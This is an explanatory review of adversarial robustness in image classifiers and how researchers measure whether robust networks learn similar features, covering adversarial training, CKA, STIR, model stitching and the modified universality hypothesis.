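# Robustness to perturbation and the similarity of features learned by neural networks

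## Background on robustness, features and representations

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a neural network to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input slightly to make it fail. Ordinary networks lack it, but researchers can train networks to have substantial robustness. Networks trained this way also differ internally from ordinary ones, and by some measures they are more similar to one another. Researchers still dispute whether robust networks really become alike, and why they would. Most of the direct evidence comes from networks that classify images.

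### Classifiers and representations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each color, and outputs a score for each possible label, such as "goldfish" or "beagle". The label with the highest score is its prediction. The layers between input and output consist of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a fixed rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on the result, called its activation.

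The weights start random. During training, a program runs the network on labeled images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Two networks that learn the same task can differ in architecture (the number, size and arrangement of their layers) or only in initialization, the random weights they started from.

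In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) follow a common convention and use "representation" to mean the activations an input produces in the layer just before the classifier. The classifier is linear, so it computes one weighted sum of those activations for each label. The representation is much smaller than the image. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, takes in about 150,000 numbers per image and reduces them to 2,048 in the layer before its classifier, which receives no other information about the image. Two networks could have similar representations but weight them differently in the classifier.

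### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail with changes that people can hardly see, which they found by optimization. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly when they added random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth as large, optimized for the network under attack, reduced accuracy to zero.

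The usual definition of such a change, as Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) give it in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, is a constrained maximization:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, f the network and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε (epsilon), that raises the loss the most. This change is called an adversarial perturbation.

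The size of a perturbation is measured with a norm, indicated by the subscript p. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. Suppose an attacker shifts each pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.01. The L-infinity size is 0.01 and the L2 size is 0.02. If the attacker instead shifts only one pixel, by 0.02, the L2 size is still 0.02 but the L-infinity size doubles to 0.02. An L2 limit therefore lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels, while an L-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel separately.

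A value of ε means little without the norm and the pixel scale. An L-infinity ε of 8 usually means 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An L2 ε of 3, common in work on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. If a perturbation of that size is spread evenly over an image's 150,000 pixel values, each changes by less than 0.008, or about two brightness steps.

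*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a single weighted sum to explain why such small perturbations matter. If an attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε at 0.01 and every weight of size 0.1, shifting ten inputs moves the sum by 0.01, and shifting 150,000 inputs moves it by 150. If the 150,000 shifts were in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.4.

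That argument led to a fast attack, which computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Stronger attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back inside the allowed range after each one.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the strength of the attack, because no attack is certain to find the worst perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of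 images. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, which suggests, but does not prove, that attacks of this type are unlikely to find much worse perturbations.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations for one digit classifier and tested them on another with smaller layers. The second network misclassified 20.3% of the altered images, while larger random noise caused no errors. Some perturbations also caused errors in networks trained on a completely different set of images. This transfer is hard to explain unless the networks share some weakness.

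### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average loss under attack. In practice, the program takes a batch of images, attacks the network in its current state, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. An optimization theorem guarantees that such updates lower the worst-case loss when the functions involved are smooth. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, but the procedure still works on them.

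Whether adversarial training works depends on the attack and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained against the one-step attack at a large ε, the network learned to withstand that attack but gained no robustness to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though they could learn the ordinary task well, because robust classification takes more capacity.

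A network trained this way is a robust network, and one trained in the ordinary way is a standard network. Researchers often label a robust network with the ε it was trained to withstand, so a standard network has an ε of 0.

Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% accuracy on these images after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The size of the drop depends on the task, as this table of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks shows. All the attacks in the table had an L2 ε of 3. Restricted ImageNet sorts a subset of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs and birds.

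| Task | Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Years of better methods have reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy in robust networks but have not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of published robust networks, lists ordinary accuracies of 50% to 84% on ImageNet at an L-infinity ε of 4, compared with a reference of 93.58%. Under attack, the same networks score between 26% and 64%. Robust networks are still substantially less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks with the same architecture.

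*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that ordinary accuracy falls as the attack used in training gets stronger, and argues that this may be unavoidable because accuracy and robustness are different goals. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and links it closely to the features a network learns.

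A simpler way to train a network for small changes is to add random noise to the training images. This takes far less computation than training against a seven-step attack, which adds seven rounds of computation before each update. But when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, it did almost nothing to defend against attack. Their standard network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. The error rate was 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training. Noise training failed because the effects of random noise tend to cancel in the weighted sum, so the training images rarely contain the changes that cause errors. It may still improve robustness to random noise, which is different from robustness to attack.

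### Features and the universality hypothesis

A feature is a property of the input that a network measures, such as fur texture. Formally, it is a function that takes an image and returns one number, for example a score for how furry the image is. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that features in a network correspond to directions in a layer's activations, which can be either single units or weighted combinations of several. A layer's representation is the collection of all its features.

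In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) divide useful features into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature still predicts the correct label after the worst perturbation that ε allows. A non-robust feature predicts the correct label on ordinary images, often through patterns that people cannot interpret, but a small perturbation can make it evidence against that label.

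The universality hypothesis is that different networks learn the same features. Olah and colleagues originally stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Later work on robustness mostly uses a narrower version, limited to networks trained on the same task.

Olah and colleagues called the claim speculative and their evidence anecdotal. In four well-known image architectures, they had found units that detect curves and others that detect boundaries between fine and coarse patterns. If such cases are typical, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across networks. Otherwise, they would have to study each important network from scratch.

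Five years earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) had tested the question more systematically in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet, changing only the random initialization. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then recorded each unit's responses across the validation images and matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose responses correlated most strongly with its own. The best matches had correlations close to 1. The worst had correlations around 0.3, so one network had learned something that no single unit in the other had. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

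The phrase "no single unit" matters because two networks can represent the same range of human faces with different numbers of units. If one uses six and the other five, pairing them one to one leaves a unit unmatched. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that the images that excite a random combination of units are as recognizably related to one another as those that excite a single unit. Comparing networks unit by unit can therefore understate what they share, and later researchers mostly compare whole representations, using scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA).

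Two detectors can also be highly correlated even though they detect different features. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for the whole body of a dog. On ordinary photographs the two would respond together nearly all the time, because dogs have fur, but a picture of a fur coat would activate only the fur detector.

### Does robustness make networks more alike?

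Standard networks share some features but not others, and adversarial training could make their features more or less similar. It rules out many solutions that would do well on ordinary images, and networks trained with fewer possible solutions might learn similar ones. But robust networks also make more mistakes, and those mistakes can differ from one network to another. If two ImageNet networks are each 76% accurate, both must be right on at least 52% of the images, so they give those images the same label. At 58% accuracy, this guaranteed overlap falls to 16%.

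The answer also depends on what "alike" means. Two networks can represent ordinary photographs similarly and yet rely on different features, as in the example of the fur and the dog. Networks that rely on similar features can still give different labels if their final classifiers weight those features differently.

Four views have taken shape, two about whether robust networks converge and two about what robust training does to features:

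- Robust networks tend toward one common set of representations whatever their architecture, as *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) proposes in what later became known as the modified universality hypothesis.
- The convergence is only partial, according to Klabunde and colleagues, because it varies with the dataset and does not extend to the networks' predictions on ordinary images.
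- Robust training works as a filter, in the account of Ilyas and colleagues: the data contain both robust and non-robust features, and training against attacks keeps a network from relying on the non-robust ones.
- Standard networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another, and robust training reduces the packing, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

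## How the similarity of two networks is measured

Researchers compare two networks by running the same images through both and summarizing the differences in a score. Representational measures compare the activations of inner layers, and functional measures compare outputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use this division in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of about fifty such scores. They warn that the two kinds of scores are not necessarily correlated.

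### Comparing representations

For each network, a researcher records the activations of one layer in a table, with a row for every image and a column for every unit. Comparing the two tables cell by cell would be meaningless, because the order of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes.

A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences. If each image is a point whose coordinates are its activations, most measures ignore the order of the coordinates, and many also ignore a rotation of the whole cloud of points. A measure can also ignore too much. One that ignores every invertible linear transformation, on the grounds that the next layer could undo it, gives nearly any two representations a perfect score once the layer has more units than there are test images.

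Linear CKA, the most popular measure, ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling. The calculation starts by subtracting each column's mean from that column. With A and B as the two resulting tables, the score is:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^{\top}A\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\;\|B^{\top}B\|_F}$$

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of BᵀA corresponds to a pair of units, one from each network, and is far from zero when their activations rise and fall together across the images or move in opposite directions. The numerator adds up the squares of these entries, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

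One can also calculate CKA by measuring how similar the representations of every pair of images are within each network, and then comparing the two sets of similarities. CKA is high when images that have similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. The two layers can have different widths.

Procrustes distance works by alignment. It rotates one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains:

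$$d(A,B)=\min_{Q}\|AQ-B\|_F$$

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. In their 2025 study of robust networks, Klabunde and colleagues first scale both tables to size 1 and add columns of zeros to the narrower one. They then report similarity as (2 − d)/2, which is 1 for a perfect match. After this scaling, d is at most √2 under the best rotation or reflection, so even completely unrelated representations score about 0.29.

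Procrustes distance has a formal advantage over CKA because it obeys the triangle inequality. If network X is close to Y, and Y is close to Z, then X and Z cannot be very far apart. CKA does not guarantee this, which makes it less suited to testing a hypothesis about a whole population of networks.

Nearest-neighbor overlap measures whether images have the same close neighbors in both networks. For each image, the researcher lists the ten images with the most similar representations in each network, then divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If the lists share five images, they contain fifteen different images in total, and the score for that image is one third. The final score is the average over all images. It depends little on how broad groups, such as dogs and cars, are placed relative to each other. CKA and Procrustes distance compare the arrangement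 of all the images, but they can miss changes in which images are closest to each other.

Klabunde and colleagues use a fourth measure, representation topology divergence, which compares how the points connect into clusters at different distances. It has no fixed scale, so it can show a trend but not an absolute level of similarity.

### How far CKA can be trusted

CKA squares the covariances between units, so large activations dominate the score. A few images with extreme activations can affect it more than thousands of ordinary ones, and CKA can miss changes in directions where activations vary little, even when a classifier depends on those directions. The formula also needs correcting when a layer has many more units than there are test images, and this problem grows with network size.

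In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a representation with a copy in which they had moved some of the points in one direction. As those points move farther away, CKA approaches a limit whose main factor is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of points in the smaller of the two groups, moved or unmoved. If the smaller group is one image out of 10,000, this factor is about 0.0001, so a single outlier that is far enough away can make two otherwise identical representations look unrelated.

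One test used two neighboring 1,000-dimensional cubes, each containing 10,000 random points. As one cube was moved away from the other, the distances within each cube did not change and the cubes remained separate, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2. A second test used the activations of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved some of the points without letting any cross a boundary between classes. CKA fell to about zero, even though a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered points with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image also greatly reduced CKA, though they had to be moved much farther.

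Those tests altered recorded activations, but Davari and colleagues also retrained a network so that its layers had whatever CKA scores with one another they chose, while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate. A version with high CKA between all layers reached 85.5%, and one with low CKA between all layers reached 85.4%. In other versions, they shaped the grid of scores like a Christmas tree or a sword, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

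High similarity scores can also be misleading. The early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10 had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of a network that had memorized random labels, even though the layers responded to drastically different patterns in the three networks.

It is uncertain how much this matters for robust networks. Nobody trained them to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues write that some of the troublesome transformations may not arise in many applications. But some do arise naturally. In earlier work on large networks, a few dominant images caused the high CKA among the later layers. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, as Klabunde and colleagues later did. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues ranked representational measures across published tests and found that none generally stood out, so CKA has no obvious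 replacement.

### Comparing predictions

Outputs are easier to compare than activations, because a label such as "beagle" means the same thing in every network. Prediction agreement is the share of images that two networks give the same label.

Raw agreement is a poor way to compare robust networks with standard ones, because the maximum possible disagreement between two networks is lower when both are more accurate. Suppose that two networks with 76% accuracy agree on 70% of images, as do two networks with 58% accuracy. Both pairs disagree on 30%, but the first pair could disagree on at most 48% and the second on at most 84%. One correction in the survey rescales disagreement so that 0 is the lowest value the accuracies allow and 1 is the highest. The more accurate pair then scores about 0.63 and the less accurate pair 0.36, so the less accurate networks are more alike than their raw agreement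 suggests.

Agreement also ignores confidence. Jensen-Shannon divergence instead compares the full lists of probabilities, p and q, that two networks assign to the labels of an image:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\log_2\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\log_2\frac{q_c}{m_c},\qquad m_c=\frac{p_c+q_c}{2}$$

The sums run over the labels c, and m is the average of the two lists. The result is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose one network gives "beagle" 51% and "goldfish" 49%, while another gives the reverse. The divergence is about 0.0003, even though the networks choose different labels. If one network instead gives "beagle" 99% and the other gives it 51%, and both give the rest to "goldfish", they choose the same label but the divergence is 0.27. Researchers average the divergence over all test images, and Klabunde and colleagues reverse the scale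 so that 1 means identical predictions.

Neither score measures how a network reaches its answer. High agreement may only mean that the test images are easy, and unusual images tend to reveal differences that ordinary images do not.

### Correlated features and image inversion

Features that usually appear together can inflate any similarity score computed on ordinary photographs. Suppose one network has a single unit that detects cat ears, and another has a single unit that detects cat tails. On four photographs, two of cats, one of a toucan and one of a goldfish, both units have activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0. With one unit per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activations, so the networks get a perfect score of 1 even though they rely on different parts of the animal.

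*If you've trained one you've trained them all* addresses this problem with image inversion, which produces images that keep what one network relies on and randomize the rest. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target image and, at random, a starting image from a different class.
2. Run the target through the network and record its representation.
3. Run the starting image through the same network and calculate the distance between the two representations.
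4. Calculate how this distance changes with each pixel of the starting image, and adjust all the pixels slightly to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the representations nearly match.

In symbols, with f(x) as the representation of image x, t as the target and s as the image that changes, the procedure minimizes the relative distance:

$$\min_{s}\;\frac{\|f(s)-f(t)\|_2}{\|f(t)\|_2}$$

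Turning the starting image into an exact copy of the target would also reduce this distance to zero. Gradient descent does not produce a copy, because it changes only what affects the network's representation and stops at a match near the starting image. If the network detects only tails, adding or removing ears does not change the distance, so gradient descent leaves the ears as they are.

The table shows the results of inverting four images through the tail network. Each inverted image has a tail if its target does, but it has ears only if its starting image did.

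| Target | Starting image | Tail unit, target | Ear unit, target | Tail unit, inverted image | Ear unit, inverted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat | Persian cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Siamese cat | teapot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toucan | tabby cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goldfish | lemon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the inverted images, the tail unit's activations are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the ear unit's are 1, 0, 1, 0. After subtracting the mean of 0.5 from each activation, the products of the two units' values for the four images are 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. They add up to zero, so CKA is 0.

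Engstrom and colleagues used nearly the same procedure in 2019 to examine what a representation contains, and found that robust networks produce inverted images that resemble the target much more closely than standard networks do. In an example from Klabunde and colleagues, inverting a picture of a fish through robust networks adds the fish's fins and texture to the starting image, but not the picture's dark background. Inverting it through standard networks leaves the starting image looking almost unchanged.

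Inverting a standard network's representation is much like making an adversarial perturbation, except that the goal is to match a target representation instead of producing a wrong label. Another network will represent the inverted image like the target image only if the perturbation transfers. Small changes have little effect on a robust network's representation, so inversion has to make larger, visible changes, which are more likely to affect other networks too. If similarity on inverted images rises with robustness, part of the rise may come from the size of these changes.

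Researchers can compute any of the earlier scores on the inverted images, including prediction agreement. The result depends on which network produced the images, so Klabunde and colleagues compare every pair of networks twice, once with each network's images.

### Shared invariance

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) use inversion to address the narrower question of whether one network ignores the changes to an image that another network ignores. They argue that scores such as CKA cannot answer this because these scores only compare responses to a fixed set of images, and testing whether a network ignores a change requires making that change.

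Their score is called STIR, for "similarity through inverted representations". Take a reference network f and a second network g. For each image in a set X, the researcher starts from random pixels and uses gradient descent to find a new image that f represents almost identically. The two images are "identically represented inputs" for f, even if they look nothing alike. The researcher then runs the original and new images through g and calculates how similar g's two sets of representations are:

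$$\mathrm{STIR}(g\mid f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{CKA}\big(g(X_i),\,g(X'_i)\big),\qquad f(X'_i)\approx f(X_i)$$

The score is an average over k sets of images. Both inputs to CKA are representations from g, so the score depends only on how much g's representations change when f's do not, and not on whether f and g arrange their representations in the same way. Two standard networks can have nearly perfect CKA on ordinary images but a much lower STIR.

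STIR(f | g) and STIR(g | f) can differ. A network that gives the same output for every image is invariant to all changes, so it shares every invariance of any other network, but other networks do not share all of its invariances. For a less extreme case, suppose that in the cat detector example f detects only tails, while g has one unit for ears and one for tails. Any change that does not affect g's output leaves the tail alone, so it does not affect f's output either, and STIR(f | g) is 1. But f is also invariant to changes to the ears, and g is not, so STIR(g | f) is lower, at about 0.71 with the activations from the table above.

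Many different images can give f the same representation, and starting from random pixels finds an arbitrary one. The worst-case version of STIR looks for the one that g represents most differently from the original, by minimizing:

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2-\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2$$

The first term keeps f's representation nearly the same, and the second pushes g's representation away. Worst-case STIR was below 0.1 for every pair of networks in Nanda and colleagues' main comparison, including two robust ones, so they judged it too pessimistic and used the arbitrary version. A high ordinary STIR therefore means that two networks share invariances for typical changes of this kind, though they still differ sharply on some images.

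### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher connects the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small stitching layer that translates the activations. The researcher then trains only the stitching layer. This layer is usually a linear map plus a constant, since a more powerful layer could solve much of the task by itself. In image networks, it applies the same map at every position in the image. If the combined network is about as accurate as the original receiver, the researcher counts the two representations as compatible.

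The stitching layer can learn from different objectives:

- Label matching trains the combined network to give the correct labels.
- Output matching trains it to reproduce the receiver's original outputs, including its mistakes.
- Direct matching ignores the outputs and makes the translated activations as close as possible to those that the receiver's own early layers would produce for the same image.

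The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal, as Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (networks that process an image as a series of patches) on CIFAR-10. They then tested whether each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself within one network, and as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another network that differed only in initialization. The table shows how often each measure picked the correct layer.

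| Measure | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, transformer | Same depth, ResNet-18 | Same depth, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Stitching, label matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |

Label matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to the stitching layer learning to produce activations that lead to the correct label but are unlike any the receiver normally gets. CKA did best in these tests despite its faults, but all the measures had trouble matching layers between transformers.

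Stitching can also succeed between networks that use entirely different information. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) showed this with images of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds. One network was trained to classify the images by color and another to classify them by digit. The two were stitched using images in which each digit always had its own background color, so either cue was enough to classify an image. The combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

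The color network might still have passed on some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of color, which contained no shapes, and stitched it into a network that had learned gray digits. They trained and tested the stitching layer only on color patches. The digit network had been 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the combined network named the color class with 100% accuracy, wherever they made the cut.

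They also tested stitching without a sender. For each class, they generated a random list of numbers, made many noisy copies of it, and fed these through a stitching layer into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was below 5% when they cut the ResNet-50 before either of its first two blocks of layers, 96.59% before the third, and 100% from the fourth onward, compared with the network's 76.13% on real photographs. In another test, they connected an ImageNet network to the final classifier of a network trained to recognize birdsong. The combined network sorted ten classes of photographs with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task.

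Smith and colleagues attribute the success of stitching to well-clustered representations. If the sender already puts each class in its own group, a linear map can often move each group to a place that the receiver assigns to some class, whatever feature formed the groups. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the groups began to overlap. Most of these experiments are more extreme than ordinary stitching, because the stitching layer learned a task that the receiver had never been trained for. The experiment on digits with matching colors is closer to normal practice, and stitching also succeeded there between networks that relied on different cues.

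A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. The representations may be incompatible, training may have missed a map that works, or the sender may not separate the classes well enough. Smith and colleagues could not stitch a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network. Their best result was 49.17% accuracy, well below the receiver's 76.13%. They suspect that the sender was not very accurate, which a plain accuracy test would have shown. This last possibility matters for robust networks, which usually separate the classes of ordinary images less well than standard networks do.

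Changing the objective does not fully solve these problems. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) argue in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that label and output matching can be too forgiving, because the stitching layer can exploit quirks in how the receiver makes decisions. Direct matching can be too strict, because it penalizes differences in activations that the receiver's later layers would ignore. They attribute the misleading successes to ordinary stitching not accounting for what each network ignores, so they train the stitching layer on images that the sender represents identically to the originals.

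## The view that robust networks converge on the same features

Image classifiers with different architectures look fairly similar when compared on ordinary photographs. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, Haydn Jones, Jacob Springer, Garrett Kenyon and Juston Moore found that this similarity drops sharply on inverted images, which isolate the features one network relies on. They also found that networks become more similar as their adversarial robustness increases. They think that having to withstand attacks restricts what a network can learn so tightly that its architecture and initialization matter little.

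### Nine architectures on ImageNet

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet, using the layer before the classifier. The average linear CKA between architectures was 0.67 on photographs from the validation set. They then made a set of inverted images for each network, taking 2,000 steps per image with no practical limit on the total change. When they compared each pair of networks on both networks' inverted images, the scores were much lower. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, attributes the difference to features that usually occur together in photographs, such as wings and cockpits.

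Similarity between architectures rose with ε on both ordinary and inverted images. Inversion makes larger changes with robust networks, but that cannot explain the rise on ordinary images. Klabunde and colleagues later confirmed the rise on ImageNet with three other measures, though they object that the original work compared only representations, without comparing predictions, and used only ImageNet.

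Jones bases the modified universality hypothesis on these results. It holds that diverse architectures converge on a similar set of features under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. The original paper says this should happen "regardless of exact training conditions", including architecture, initialization and learning settings. If so, a researcher could learn something about all other robust networks by analyzing one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), by the same group, had already suggested that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones.

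### How a constraint can select one solution

A linear classifier with two features shows how robustness could make networks more alike. Suppose it has to tell cats from toucans. One feature measures cat ears and the other a cat's tail, and both equal 1 for every cat and −1 for every toucan. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the two and outputs "cat" if the sum is positive.

The weights (1, 0) use only the ears, (0, 1) only the tail, and (0.5, 0.5) both. In all three cases the weighted sum is 1 for cats and −1 for toucans, so the margin (the distance from zero on the correct side) is 1 and the ordinary loss is the same. Because the two features always have the same value, gradient descent on that loss changes both weights by the same amount at every step. The initial difference between the weights therefore stays the same, so two networks with different initializations can end up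 relying on different parts of the cat.

Now let an attacker change the features by a total L2 distance of up to ε. With x as the features, y as the correct label (1 or −1) and w as the weights, the worst-case margin is:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\,\|w\|_2$$

The L2 norm of the weights is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only about 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5). The balanced classifier loses less of its margin because the attacker has to divide the change between the ears and the tail, whereas against a classifier that uses only the ears, the attacker can put the whole change into the ears. Adversarial training with an L2 attack therefore favors the balanced weights, whatever the initialization.

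In an L-infinity attack, the attacker can instead shift each feature by the full ε, so dividing the weight between two features gives no protection. The margin falls by ε times the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values). That norm is 1 for all three classifiers, so the attack is no basis for choosing among them.

The table shows how the choice of weights narrows as ε grows. The two weights add up to 1, and each entry gives the range of weights on the ears for which the classifier still labels every attacked image correctly.

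| ε | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any weight | any weight |
| 0.5 | −0.82 to 1.82 | −0.50 to 1.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 to 1.11 | −0.06 to 1.06 |
| 1.2 | 0.19 to 0.81 | none |
| 1.4 | 0.43 to 0.57 | none |

Under the L2 attack, the range narrows toward 0.5 as ε approaches 1.41, beyond which no classifier works. This fits Jones and colleagues' observation that similarity rises with ε. The L-infinity attack rules out some solutions, such as weights of 2 and −1, but it never narrows the range beyond 0 to 1.

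For any attack norm, the margin falls by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the most that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) proves that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, the most robust one has the smallest dual norm among those with a margin of at least 1. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes a similar result for support vector machines, a classic type of linear classifier. Training them against L2 changes amounts to penalizing the L2 norm of the weights, and training against L-infinity changes amounts to penalizing the L1 norm.

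The tie under the L-infinity attack depends on the two features being equally strong. If the tail feature were 1.1 for cats and −1.1 for toucans, the most robust classifier against L-infinity attacks would put all its weight on the tail. The most robust classifier against L2 attacks would still split its weight almost evenly, with about 48% on the ears and 52% on the tail. So even if robustness selects a single solution, networks trained against different kinds of attack may arrive at different ones.

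Only one linear classifier is best against the L2 attack here, because the average of two good ones is also good and its weights have a smaller L2 norm unless the two point in the same direction. Averaging the weights of two deep networks usually produces a network that doesn't work, so deep networks could have many separate solutions that are equally robust. We can only find out by experiment whether training leads to similar ones.

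The example also suggests why Jones and colleagues found that robust networks overlap asymmetrically with standard ones. Suppose someone inverts a picture of a cat through the balanced classifier, starting from a toucan. Gradient descent changes both features equally, so the result has a cat's ears and tail, and the ears-only and tail-only classifiers both classify it as a cat. Inverting the same picture through the tail-only classifier gives a toucan with a cat's tail. The balanced classifier's sum for that image is zero, which favors neither class. If robust networks use more of the available evidence in this way, images inverted through them should work on standard networks better than the reverse.

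### Shared invariance in pairs of networks

Nanda and colleagues measured an asymmetry in this direction with STIR, their score for shared invariance. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in initialization. The robust networks were trained to withstand L2 attacks with an ε of 1. Each comparison used 1,000 training images, plus new images that the reference network represented almost identically to them. The table gives averages over five runs. For pairs with the same kind of training, it shows results with each network as the reference.

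| Reference network | Second network | STIR | Worst-case STIR | CKA, ordinary images | Prediction agreement, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | standard | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.97 | 52%, 35% |
| robust | robust | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.94 | 89%, 90% |
| robust | standard | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 56% |
| standard | robust | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 14% |

On ordinary images, CKA is slightly lower for the robust pair than for the standard pair, but STIR is clearly higher. A change that one robust network ignores has little effect on the other, and the two give the same label to about nine in ten of the new images.

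Some of this similarity follows directly from adversarial training, which teaches all robust networks to ignore small changes. Nanda and colleagues expected robust networks to share more invariances for this reason. Images that a robust network represents identically also tend to look alike, so a second robust network may ignore the remaining differences simply because they are small. A STIR of 0.93 is therefore weaker evidence of shared features than it seems.

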